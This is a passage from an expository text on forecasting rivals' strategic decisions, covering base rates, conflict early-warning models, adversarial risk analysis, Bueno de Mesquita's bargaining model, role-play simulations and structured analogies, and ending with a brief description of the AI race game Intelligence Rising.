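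Laplace's starting assumption is also a problem, because with no past cases the rule gives 50%, which is far too high for most drastic acts. If every pair of UN members had 76 years of peace behind it, the rule would predict about 240 new wars a year, 30 times the number of conflicts PRIO counted in 2025. The rule works best when the forecaster has no other evidence, but for most unprecedented acts there is some, such as how often similar states or companies have taken similar steps.

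### Two common errors

People often give nearly the same probability for three months as for six. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes experiments in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers asked forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for the next three months and 41% for the next six. Those answers imply that if the regime survived the first three months, its chance of falling in the next three would be under 2%. If the risk had been constant over the six months, 40% for three months would mean 64% for six.

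Mellers also asked "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in a large forecasting tournament. They gave 15% for the shorter period and 24% for the one twice as long. A constant hazard would turn 15% into 28%, so 24% is slightly low, though it would be right if the danger to Assad was greatest in the first months. Questions about invasions and model releases have the same structure, even though the fall of a regime is not a rival's decision. A forecaster can check for the error by giving each half of the period its own probability and combining them.

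The other common error is misjudging how often the status quo holds. In Metaculus's tournament for AI forecasting systems in the second quarter of 2025, 58% of the 348 questions were binary, and 80% of those resolved No, compared with 70% on the site's main feed. A forecaster who put 20% on every binary question in the tournament would have had a Brier score of 0.16, much better than the 0.25 from putting 50% on each.

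Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters to state how much time is left and what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and tells them that good forecasters give the status quo extra weight. The system that won the tournament used separate research reports for historical rates and the details of the case. This may have helped, though Metaculus concluded that the choice of language model mattered more than the instructions given to it.

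The 80% isn't a base rate for strategic decisions, because the questions also covered sports, elections and economics, and the share of No answers depends on how people word them. If nothing changes, "Will the company drop its pledge by December?" resolves No, but "Will the pledge still be in force in December?" resolves Yes. A forecaster who starts from a good base rate and then lowers it because most questions resolve No is counting the same evidence twice.

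Putting too much weight on the status quo also causes errors. A forecaster who did so would have given the invasion of Ukraine a low probability up to the day it began.

### Statistical forecasts of conflict

For states, statistical systems can supply first probabilities for many countries at once and update them every month. One of the best known, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. The Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University developed it, and the European Union's diplomatic service and the United Nations Development Programme use it.

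These forecasts depend mostly on past violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts from VIEWS and a rival model for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many. The rival model predicted that eight squares would.

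More elaborate models have struggled to improve on forecasts based on recent history. Thirteen research institutions submitted forecasts of conflict deaths between July 2024 and June 2025 to a challenge run by VIEWS. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre 2024) set out the models and the scoring in public before that period began, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcome. In February 2025, PRIO reported that VIEWS's own benchmark, Conflictology, which treats recent death tolls as the range of likely future ones, was leading the rankings for both countries and smaller areas.

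A system can rank places by risk very well and still raise many false alarms. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) tests a model on a 36-month forecasting window and reports an AUC of 0.93, meaning that the model gives a randomly chosen conflict case a higher risk than a randomly chosen peaceful case 93% of the time. Its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that prove correct across all possible alarm levels, was only 0.27. The best VIEWS model in the comparison did slightly better. Both scores include places where fighting was already under way, which are by far the easiest to predict.

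*Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes ConflictForecast, a separate system, and reports its accuracy on new conflicts separately. The system combines each country's history of violence with the topics of millions of newspaper articles. A month counts as armed conflict when violence kills at least 0.5 people per million inhabitants. When forecasting up to 12 months ahead, the system caught more than half of all outbreaks, and over 80% of its alarms were correct. For outbreaks after more than five years of peace, it caught about 20%, and only about 20% of its alarms were correct, so for every 100 such outbreaks it would catch about 20, miss about 80 and raise about 80 false alarms.

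That is still useful, because the ordinary chance of an outbreak in such a peaceful country is only a few per cent a year, and an alarm means the chance is several times higher. The results need some caution, because most of them come from running the system on past years as if the future were unknown. Mueller and colleagues have published forecasts in real time only since July 2021. They found that a version using news alone did relatively better in countries with long histories of peace, where past violence gives little warning.

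For a forecaster of rivals' decisions, a bigger limitation is that ConflictForecast does not predict invasions of one country by another. VIEWS does cover wars between states, but it forecasts deaths, not whether a government will choose to attack. PRIO published a list of the ten countries or territories where VIEWS forecast the most battle deaths in 2026, from Ukraine with 28,300 to Burkina Faso with 1,200, and Iran was not on it. By early March the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Iran fired missiles or drones at all six Gulf countries on the first day, according to CFR's *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*. The list gives no probability of a new war, so nobody can score it as a miss, but a reader who used it to look for one would have looked at other countries.

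Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UNDP, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including VIEWS, and only once fighting has started. He considers all models unreliable for new conflicts. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the AI systems available in April 2025, because such events are too rare to provide much training data and often depend on individual leaders whose intentions are hard to work out even with good classified intelligence.

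## Modelling the rival's choice

A base rate is the same for every rival in the reference class. Two leaders who have massed the same number of troops start from the same probability, even if one is desperate and the other is content with the status quo. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to estimate what each leader wants and believes, then work out what that leader would do as a result.

Classical game theory assumes that everyone reasons perfectly and expects everyone else to do the same, but people often don't. The Financial Times once asked its readers to pick a number from 0 to 100 and offered a prize to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If people pick at random, the average is 50 and the best answer is 33. If everyone works that out, the best answer is 22, and so on down to 0, the only answer that perfect reasoners could all give. The readers' average guess was about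 19, which made 13 the winning number.

Philip Tetlock uses this contest as evidence against forecasting with game theory. In *Judging Judgment*, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) replies that readers had a reason to avoid 0 because they expected many people to tie for the prize. On either account, anyone who forecast 0 misjudged how the readers reasoned or what they wanted.

*Adversarial risk analysis* allows for both mistakes. The forecaster estimates the rival's beliefs and preferences, attaches uncertainty to them, and computes how often such a rival would choose to act. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) presents the method as a way for a decision-maker to choose her best move once she has a probability for each of her opponent's possible moves, but a forecaster needs only the probabilities.

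### From two estimates to a probability

In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) reduce the method to two numbers. For example, a government might ban exports of a material another country needs to make chips. If the ban works, the other country makes concessions, which is the government's best outcome and has a value of 1. If it fails, the other country retaliates and finds new suppliers, which is the worst outcome and has a value of 0. Doing nothing has a value between 0 and 1.

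To find that value, the forecaster asks how likely success would have to be before the government preferred the ban to doing nothing. This threshold, *pB*, is the value of doing nothing. The government's own estimate of the chance of success is *pC*, so the ban's expected value is pC × 1 + (1 − pC) × 0 = pC. A government that maximises expected value therefore imposes the ban if pC is greater than pB.

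Suppose the forecaster's best estimates are pB = 0.5 and pC = 0.6. If both were exact, the ban would be certain. But the forecaster can't interview the rival, and might think pB could also be 0.3 or 0.7 and pC 0.4 or 0.8. The table gives each middle value a 50% chance and each outer value 25%, and treats the two estimates as independent.

| | pB = 0.3 | pB = 0.5 | pB = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pC = 0.4 | Ban, 6.25% | No ban, 12.5% | No ban, 6.25% |
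| pC = 0.6 | Ban, 12.5% | Ban, 25% | No ban, 12.5% |
| pC = 0.8 | Ban, 6.25% | Ban, 12.5% | Ban, 6.25% |

The government imposes the ban in six of the nine combinations, and their probabilities add up to 69%.

Gomez and colleagues replace the table with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

P(act) = Φ((pC − pB)/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the forecaster's uncertainty about the gap between pC and pB, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. The table's uncertainties amount to a σ of 0.2, and Φ(0.1/0.2) is again 69%. With a σ of 0.5 the forecast drops to 58%. (The paper prints the variance, σ², in the denominator, but the calculation needs the standard deviation. Dividing by the variance would turn the 69% into 99%.)

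As σ grows, the forecast approaches 50%, which is too high for a rare act. A forecaster who knows nothing about a particular leader in a crisis should stay near the 17% base rate for full-scale war. One remedy is to choose starting values that reproduce the base rate. With a σ of 0.5, the formula gives 17% when pB is 0.48 higher than pC, and the forecaster can then adjust pB or pC as they learn about the leader.

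The most important input, pC, is easy to get wrong because it is the rival's own estimate of its chances, however mistaken. Imagine a leader who would invade if he thought a quick victory was at least 50% likely. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is 30% and enters that as pC gets a forecast of 16%, with a σ of 0.2. But if the leader's generals have convinced him it is 80%, the forecast should be 93%, even if the attack looks foolish from outside. Similarly, pB should reflect the value the rival places on peace. Forecasters who enter their own value instead are *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that the rival values things as they do.

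The result is the chance that the rival chooses to act at any time. To forecast action by a deadline, the forecaster has to multiply it by the chance that the rival, if it chooses to act, does so in time.

Many rivals have more than two options. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) gives the general method, which also covers a rival who is unsure what the other side will do. The forecaster describes the rival's possible values and beliefs as probability distributions. A computer then draws one set of values and beliefs, calculates the expected value of every option and records the best. After thousands of draws, an option's forecast probability is the share of draws in which it was best. This probability can look more precise than it is, because the forecaster has to assume the mathematical form of the rival's preferences, as *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis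 Models* (2021) acknowledges, and extra draws don't correct a wrong assumption.

### Rivals who don't maximise

The normal model assumes that the rival always picks the better option and that only the forecaster is uncertain. Gomez and colleagues also tried two rules under which the rival's own choice is partly random.

| Rule | Chance that the rival acts | With pB = 0.5 and pC = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
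| Strict expected utility | 1 if pC > pB, 0 if pC < pB | 100% |
| Normal model, σ = 0.2 | Φ((pC − pB)/σ) | 69% |
| Normal model, σ = 0.5 | Φ((pC − pB)/σ) | 58% |
| Ratio rule | pC/(pC + pB) | 55% |
| Logit rule | e^pC/(e^pC + e^pB) | 52% |

Economists use the logit rule to describe choices when biases, rules of thumb and slips make them less predictable. They normally estimate the effect of these errors from observed choices. Nobody can do that for a leader who faces a decision only once, and Gomez and colleagues put pB and pC into the formula unscaled. The 52% figure depends heavily on the lack of scaling. If both numbers are first multiplied by 8, the logit rule also gives 69%.

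The ratio rule makes the odds of acting equal to pC/pB. Researchers have used a version of it to forecast terrorist threats. Oddly, the same gap between pB and pC has a larger effect when both are small. If pB is 0.05 and pC is 0.10, the rule gives a 67% probability of acting, but if they are 0.85 and 0.90, it gives 51%.

### An experiment with three real decisions

In April 2019 Gomez and colleagues tested the method on 96 people in a laboratory, paying them according to how accurate their forecasts were. The participants forecast whether, within the next 30 days, the British prime minister Theresa May would call an election, the head of Coca-Cola would announce a cannabis drink, and the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition.

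For each decision, participants first gave a direct probability. To find pB, the experimenters asked them what the decision-maker, for example May, would do if she knew she had a 100% chance of winning, a 90% chance, and so on down the scale. pB was the chance at which participants thought she would no longer call the election. They then estimated her actual chance of winning, which served as pC, and gave the direct probability again.

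About 30% of the 288 initial forecasts contradicted the participant's own view of the rival. Some participants thought May's chance of winning was lower than she would require to call the election, yet gave more than a 50% chance that she would call it. Others made the opposite mistake. Nearly 64% of the participants contradicted themselves at least once.

Gomez and colleagues then used each of the four rules to calculate new forecasts from each person's pB and pC. The normal, ratio and logit rules had better Brier scores than the direct forecasts. The strict rule did worse, because each of its forecasts of 0% or 100% gets either a perfect score or the worst possible one. Under every rule, around half of the recalculated forecasts still scored worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

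The experiment is weak evidence that modelling the rival helps. It had 288 forecasts but only three outcomes, so a different decision by Theresa May would have changed the scores of 96 forecasts. Nadal's choice of tournaments also depends largely on the tennis calendar, so it is a poor stand-in for a strategic decision.

Much of the gain also seems to have come from caution. For any pB and pC, all four rules put the forecast on the same side of 50%, so they differ only in how far from 50% it falls. Yet the strict rule did worse than the direct forecasts, while the other three did better. The logit rule can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%, whatever the participant believes about the rival.

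The answer to all three questions appears to have been No, since May called no general election that spring, Nadal was playing on clay and Coca-Cola announced no such drink. If so, about 59% of the direct forecasts were on the right side of 50%, compared with about 53% of the recalculated ones. The recalculated forecasts would then have been wrong slightly more often, so they must have scored better because their misses were smaller.

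Simply moving forecasts towards 50% can have this effect. Suppose two people give 90% and 10% for an event that doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Moving each forecast halfway to 50% gives 70% and 30%, and the average drops to 0.29, though nobody has learned anything about the rival. The weaker forecaster's score improves to 0.49, while the better one's worsens to 0.09. Gomez and colleagues found this pattern in their data, and it was strongest for the logit rule.

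They also averaged the recalculated forecasts of the participants who had never contradicted themselves, and this average scored 0.194. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster who gave a 44% chance to each of three events that didn't happen would have scored the same.

A fairer test would cover dozens of decisions and compare the recalculated forecasts with direct forecasts moved towards 50% by the same amount. The question about the rival's beliefs should also be worded more carefully. The Spanish wording used for pC was about what chance May *really* had of winning, so participants gave their own estimate, but the method requires May's.

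Participants revised roughly 30% of their direct forecasts after thinking about pB and pC, and those forecasts improved by an average of 0.05 on the Brier score. This is the most encouraging result, and it doesn't depend on a formula. The evidence is limited because participants chose whether to revise and the same three outcomes determined their scores, but the exercise takes only a few minutes and can expose a contradiction worth resolving.

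### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Bueno de Mesquita's expected-utility model includes many actors at once. Each has a position on a line of possible outcomes, an amount of power and a *salience*, meaning how much the issue matters to that actor compared with its other concerns. Experts on the country or issue supply the numbers.

Scholz, Calbert and Smith's *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* reprints one of his examples, about how many years ten European countries should have before new emission standards applied to medium-sized cars. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg wanted four years. Belgium, Ireland and Greece wanted seven, and Britain, France and Italy wanted ten. Each country's weight is its power multiplied by its salience. The four-year countries have a total weight of 24.8, the seven-year countries 9.3 and the ten-year countries 33.6. Seven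 years is the weighted median, because neither the four-year countries nor the ten-year countries have a majority of the weight on their own.

The model then compares the countries in pairs. Britain considers whether to challenge Germany and press it to accept ten years. Countries that prefer ten years to four have a weight of 33.6 and those that prefer four have 24.8, while the seven-year countries are indifferent. Britain's chance of winning a contest is therefore 33.6/(33.6 + 24.8), or 58%. Germany's salience is 80 out of 100, which the model treats as an 80% chance that it resists. If getting its way is worth 1 to Britain and giving in is worth 0, a challenge is worth

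0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.66

Britain challenges if it expects less than that from leaving Germany alone. The model usually assumes that an unchallenged country has a 50% chance of staying put and otherwise moves towards the weighted median. Every country does this calculation for every other, and also estimates how the other country sees the contest. Countries shift their positions in response, and the process repeats until the model's stopping rule is met.

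Small errors in the inputs can change the weighted median a great deal. If the experts had put Britain's salience at 95 instead of 90, the countries favouring ten years would have had a narrow majority, and the weighted median would have jumped from seven years to ten. The weighted average would have stayed at about 7.4 years.

Outsiders have had difficulty checking the model itself. Scholz and colleagues found errors and gaps in the published descriptions and had to piece together several papers to reproduce the published results. Bueno de Mesquita has not released the code, which belongs to his former firm, but he says his papers contain enough of the mathematics for others to build something close to it. He also has not described in the open literature how he collects the experts' estimates.

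### The claim of 90% accuracy

Much of the model's reputation comes from its use at the CIA. Stanley Feder, a former analyst there, said in Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* that he had used it well over a thousand times since the early 1980s. He found it more than 90% accurate, and correct every time it disagreed with the experts. A Hoover Institution profile quotes him saying that the CIA tested it on scores of issues before the outcomes were known. One published success was a 1984 forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iranian politics after Ayatollah Khomeini. Khomeini had named someone else as his successor, but in 1989 Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president.

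Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, cites accuracy of about 90% across more than 1,700 cases. He concedes that the figure's meaning "is not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments lack an explanation of how accuracy was measured. Kesten Green noticed that the analysts who supplied the model's inputs had also been right about 90% of the time. In Green's own experiments, role-players forecast conflicts better than game theorists did.

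Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out half of the comparison. In Feder's evaluation, the model and the analysts both pointed in the right direction 90% of the time, but the model hit the "bull's eye" in about 60% of cases and the analysts only half as often. That would be a real advantage, but it depends on what Feder counted as a bull's eye. The 90% figure measures a standard so loose that the analysts met it as well. Neither figure measures the model's confidence in its forecasts, so neither can be converted into a Brier score.

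In *Reading tarot on K Street*, a review of Bueno de Mesquita's 2009 book, Tetlock compares a 90% hit rate to that of a meteorologist who predicts no rain in Phoenix. He also asks for the false-alarm rate, since anyone can predict every war by predicting war all the time. In reply, Bueno de Mesquita lists 18 of the questions put to the model, including what policy Egypt would adopt towards Israel and what the Philippines would do about American military bases. These were much harder to predict than the weather in Phoenix. But the list also includes the price of crude oil and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed, so the 90% is not a success rate for rivals' decisions alone.

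Bueno de Mesquita also tested a newer version of the model against a rule that predicts no change. Using data from 1980, the model forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. The no-change rule was more accurate in the 1980s, with an average error of 8 points out of 100 compared with the model's 16. By 2001–2008 the model was more accurate, with an average error of 19 points compared with 29. Its advantage appeared only after a decade, which is too late for most forecasts of single decisions. He also ran the test when the outcomes were already known.

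Tetlock's most serious objection is that the model may do no better than an average of the experts' inputs. Tests on European Union decisions support this objection for the original model. The table gives the average error on a scale of 0 to 100, with every country given equal power. The weighted average uses only the countries' starting positions and salience, without bargaining.

| EU issues | Original model | Weighted average | New model |
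|---|---|---|---|
| 9 issues with complete data | 21.5 | 11.8 | 8.9 |
| 37 issues with no earlier agreement to fall back on | 29.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 |
| 111 new issues | 31.1 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| All 162 issues (not including the 9) | 30.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |

The original model, the one behind the 90% claim, did worse than the weighted average in every row. Bueno de Mesquita replies that he designed it for disputes in which the parties can coerce each other, whereas the EU is a cooperative body whose members trade votes. The new model does do best where bargaining was probably most competitive, but its clearest win covers only nine issues. *Bargaining power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) reports a lower average error on the full set, 19.5, using a different model that also accounts for salience.

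Such comparisons were "exceptionally rare" in political science when *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2004) reviewed an earlier set. They also left out some serious competitors. *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (Cato Unbound, 2011) objects that a contest between about six quantitative methods gives no chance to "foxes", Tetlock's name for forecasters who draw on many ideas instead of one theory.

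### When the rival is divided

The two-number form of adversarial risk analysis gives the rival one set of values and one set of beliefs. That works reasonably well for a decision like the invasion of Ukraine, which depended on Putin and a handful of advisers. It works much less well for a company, because the board, investors and staff can want different things, and each may be able to stop or force a decision.

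Suppose an AI developer has finished a model, and a forecaster thinks the board is 60% likely to favour releasing it this quarter, the investors 70% and the staff 40%. The forecast depends on how the company settles disagreements. The middle column below shows the forecast if the three groups' views are independent. The last column shows it if their views move together, so that anything that persuades the staff also persuades the board, and anything that persuades the board also persuades the investors.

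| How the company decides | Independent views | Linked views |
|---|---|---|
| Any group can block the release | 17% | 40% |
| Two of the three groups are enough | 60% | 60% |
| Any group can force the release | 93% | 70% |

The forecast for the company ranges from 17% to 93%, even though the forecaster's opinion of each group stays the same. Averaging the three groups into a single rival would give 57% and hide that range.

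Outsiders often don't know which decision rule applies, and the rule can change during a dispute. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within a week. A model of the board's aims and beliefs might have predicted the dismissal but would have missed the reversal, because that depended on the staff and Microsoft, who had no vote on the board.

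Bueno de Mesquita's model can represent such a company better, because it gives each group its own position, power and salience. His newer version also lets power change from round to round, though by rules he chose. But both versions put every outcome on a single line, and some disputes don't fit on one. Suppose the choices are a full release, a staged release and a pause. The board prefers a pause, then a staged release, then a full one. The staff prefer a staged release, then a full one, then a pause. The investors want a full release, but would rather pause than have a staged release, which would reveal the model to competitors and earn little. Two of the three groups then prefer a pause to a staged release, two prefer a staged release to a full one, and two prefer a full release to a pause.

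Whichever option the company picks, two of its three groups would prefer the same alternative. The company as a whole therefore has no consistent preference for a forecaster to estimate, even if the forecaster knows everything about the groups. The outcome depends on who sets the agenda and which option comes up last.

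## Acting out the rival and comparing past cases

When a rival company or government is divided, a forecaster can have people act out the argument. In a *simulated interaction*, people play the parties to a conflict, and the decision they reach is the forecast. The forecaster doesn't have to put numbers on the rival's values or work out beforehand which faction will win. In the main tests, forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong compared the decisions students reached in role-plays with those the real parties had made.

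### How a simulated interaction works

The organiser writes a description of the conflict as it stood before the decision, a short account of each role, and a list of decisions the parties might reach. For a test on a past conflict, the organiser also disguises the parties so that players can't answer from memory.

One of the cases in Green (2002), *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, was a nurses' strike. Management had offered the nurses a much smaller pay rise than it had given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. In each group, two players represented the union, two represented management and one acted as mediator. They wore name badges, introduced themselves in character and could talk privately as well as in formal meetings. If the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept mediation, as employment law required of the real parties. At the end, the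 players chose the option on the list that matched their group's decision. If they had run out of time, they recorded what they thought the group would have decided.

Players read their role before they read about the dispute. The order may matter, because a role changes how people interpret the facts. Green cites an experiment in which everyone read identical material about a lawsuit and estimated a fair judgment. Those who expected to represent the complainant gave different estimates from those who expected to represent the defendant.

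Of the 22 groups, 18 chose the settlement that the real parties had reached, so the forecast for that settlement would have been 82%. With few groups, the raw share can be too extreme. If all of them agree, it claims certainty. Laplace's rule for events without precedent extends to this case. If *k* of *n* groups reach a decision and the list has *m* options, the probability is

P = (k + 1)/(n + m)

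The nurses' list had three options, so adding one to each option's count turns 18 of 22 groups into 19/25, or 76%, and gives an option that no group chose 4% instead of zero. Such lists contain no dates, so the chance that the rival acts in time needs a separate estimate, as in adversarial risk analysis.

### Role-players against game theorists

The 2002 experiment covered six conflicts and combined Green's own role-plays with earlier ones by Armstrong and his colleagues. Role-players chose the real decision in 64% of 158 simulations. Game theorists did so in 37% of 99 forecasts, and people using their unaided judgement, mostly students, in 28% of 207. Picking from the lists at random would have been right 27% of the time. (All these percentages are averages across conflicts, so a conflict with many forecasts counts no more than one with few.)

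*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped one of the six conflicts and added three. The table shows how often each method's forecast matched the real decision.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
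| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| A steel company's managers debate buying new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
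| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The averages cover 354 forecasts by students using their judgement, 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists and 105 simulations. Few people expected this ranking. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, conflict managers and others how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-players and 30% for novices' judgement.

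Combining the groups improved accuracy further. When Green used the role-players' most common decision as the forecast, it was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common choice was right in three. The role-players' forecast failed in the artists' dispute, where the Dutch government gave in to the artists' demands and most groups expected it to concede less. Running more simulations there would only have made the forecaster more confident in the wrong answer. Extra groups reduce the effect of chance, but they all start from the same description and repeat any mistake in it.

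Of the eight conflicts, the Euphrates dispute involved decisions most like those that intelligence analysts forecast. In 1975 Syria began filling the reservoir behind a new dam, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Troops massed on the border and Iraq threatened to bomb the dam before Saudi Arabia called the two governments together. Nine of ten student groups reached the real outcome, in which Syria agreed to release more water. That is impressive for a crisis with mobilised armies, but the crisis ended without war, and no conflict in the set tests whether role-players can foresee an invasion.

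A role-play can also predict correctly and be ignored. In 1999 the New Zealand government split its electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a competitor, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies. The executives ignored the result because they did not believe real competitors would behave as they themselves had in the game. A manager later told Green that the game had predicted what happened, "as we were to find out to our cost". This is one company's recollection, and nobody would have told the story if the game had been wrong.

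### How far to trust the experiments

Eight conflicts is a small sample, however many students took part. If role-players and game theorists were equally good, the role-players would have a (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, chance of doing better in all eight, so luck is a poor explanation for the ranking. The size of their advantage is much less certain, because seven correct forecasts out of eight are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%.

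The researchers also chose the conflicts, partly because information about them was easy to get. Commentators on the 2002 results suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. In reply, Green looked up the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast in published work, and picked the takeover, the water dispute and the pay grievance to match. Game theorists were right 39% of the time on the new conflicts, up from 26% on the earlier ones, but role-players were right 63% of the time on the new ones.

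The conflict that Green dropped was between a drug company's board and the consumers of one of its drugs. It was the only one in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players, by 84% to 76%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, had left it out because the consumers had no part in the simulation, so the players were not interacting with an opponent. That rule is sensible for a method called simulated interaction, but Armstrong applied it after seeing the results. Including the conflict would narrow the role-players' lead from 31 percentage points to 27.

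A more damaging objection is that the game theorists may not have used much game theory. Green wrote to 558 of them for the first study, and 21 sent back forecasts, spending about 40 minutes on each. Five economics students rated the explanations for evidence of game-theory knowledge, and the average was 2.6 out of 10. Forecasts with higher-rated explanations were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the others, but the gap could be due to chance. Green accepts that nobody appears to have built a formal model. The experiments therefore show that asking a game theorist for an opinion helps little, but not how role-playing would compare with a formal model such as Bueno de Mesquita's or an adversarial risk analysis.

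Players might have recognised a disguised conflict. Green asked them whether they had, and would have excluded anyone who correctly identified one of the three new cases, but nobody did. In the first study, he removed the forecast of a game theorist who had recognised a conflict, and one player recognised the steel company but could not recall what it had decided. Undetected recognition is more of a risk in a group, since one player who knows the answer can steer the rest. But if recognition were common, the students who used their own judgement should have beaten chance by more than three points.

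Hindsight may also have affected the results. Six of the eight lists of options were compiled after the conflict had ended, which guaranteed that the right answer was on the list. All three sets of forecasters saw the same list, so this can't easily explain why one did better. But 62% is probably too optimistic for a live forecast, where the rival may do something the organiser never thought of. Even afterwards, it was sometimes debatable which option had come true. For three of the conflicts, most of a panel of five raters thought that no option fully matched the outcome. Green therefore also compared the forecasts by how useful the raters thought they would have been, on a scale from 0 to 10. Role-players averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1.

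The most obvious gap in the evidence is the lack of an independent test. In 2005 Green could find no comparison of this kind apart from his own and Armstrong's, and both men recommend the method. The most convincing test would have a different team describe conflicts that are still unresolved and publish the groups' decisions before the outcomes are known. The simulations would take fairly little work. Green estimates that ten of them, with six students each, would take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 to write the description.

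### Imagining the role without acting it

Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, tested the common advice to "stand in the other person's shoes", which is far easier to follow than recruiting students to act out the roles. They asked people to think about how the parties in nine conflicts would see the situation and then forecast their decisions. The 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, were right in 31% of 101 forecasts, and 103 undergraduates were right in 33% of 107. Chance accuracy was 28%, and groups who acted out the roles reached 60%.

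So reading about every party and trying to see things their way made almost no difference. One likely reason is that a single person has to imagine both sides' moves and responses, and an early error carries through the later steps. In a simulation, somebody else supplies the response, and it may be one the first player would never have imagined. An analyst told to think like the rival may therefore believe they have stopped mirror-imaging without forecasting any better.

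The finding gives reason to doubt adversarial risk analysis, which also relies on one person to imagine the rival's point of view. The improvement that Gomez and colleagues found is too small to remove that doubt.

### Structured analogies

Forecasters often compare a crisis with an earlier one, and they tend to pick the case that supports what they already think. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) describes a more disciplined method, called structured analogies. Experts list past cases that resemble the present one, rate how similar each is, and match each case's outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers.

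Suppose an expert used the method in January 2022 to forecast whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The similarity ratings here are invented.

| Earlier case | Similarity, out of 10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russian build-up near Ukraine, spring 2021 | 8 | No invasion |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | 7 | Invasion |
| Poland, 1980–81 | 6 | No invasion |
| Afghanistan, 1979 | 5 | Invasion |

An administrator who takes only the closest case would forecast no invasion. Weighting the cases by similarity gives (7 + 5)/(8 + 7 + 6 + 5), or a 46% chance of invasion. If the expert regards the spring build-up as the start of the same crisis and leaves it out, the figure rises to 12/18, or 67%. The expert still has to make such choices, but the procedure records them so that a colleague can challenge them. Unlike taking a base rate, the procedure uses only a few cases and weights them unequally.

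In tests on eight conflicts, experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, and experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Those using structured analogies who could think of at least two, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time. Letting experts work together did not help. INFORMS reports in *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* that structured analogies cut errors by 39% for experts who could think of two or more analogies.

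The 60% figure warrants more caution than the 46%. Relevant experience was not randomly assigned, and disputes that remind experts of several familiar cases may be easier to forecast. The subgroup must also have been small. Green's (2003) doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports only 60 forecasts by experts working alone with the method, across all levels of experience. Their overall accuracy was 45%, almost the same as the 46%.

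The thesis also compares the methods directly, and students acting out the conflicts beat experts using analogies by 62% to 45%. If a forecaster has no students available, analogies still seem better than an expert's unaided opinion. They will be weakest for acts with few precedents, such as an AI company abandoning a safety pledge, because the expert might have to use cases from other industries and give them low similarity ratings.

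### Games about competition in AI

One role-playing exercise in AI policy is *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about a race to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes its first structured version, in which two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. On each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree" that determines which inventions depend on which. Teams choose without knowing the others' moves, and a facilitator then resolves all the moves together. The game tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

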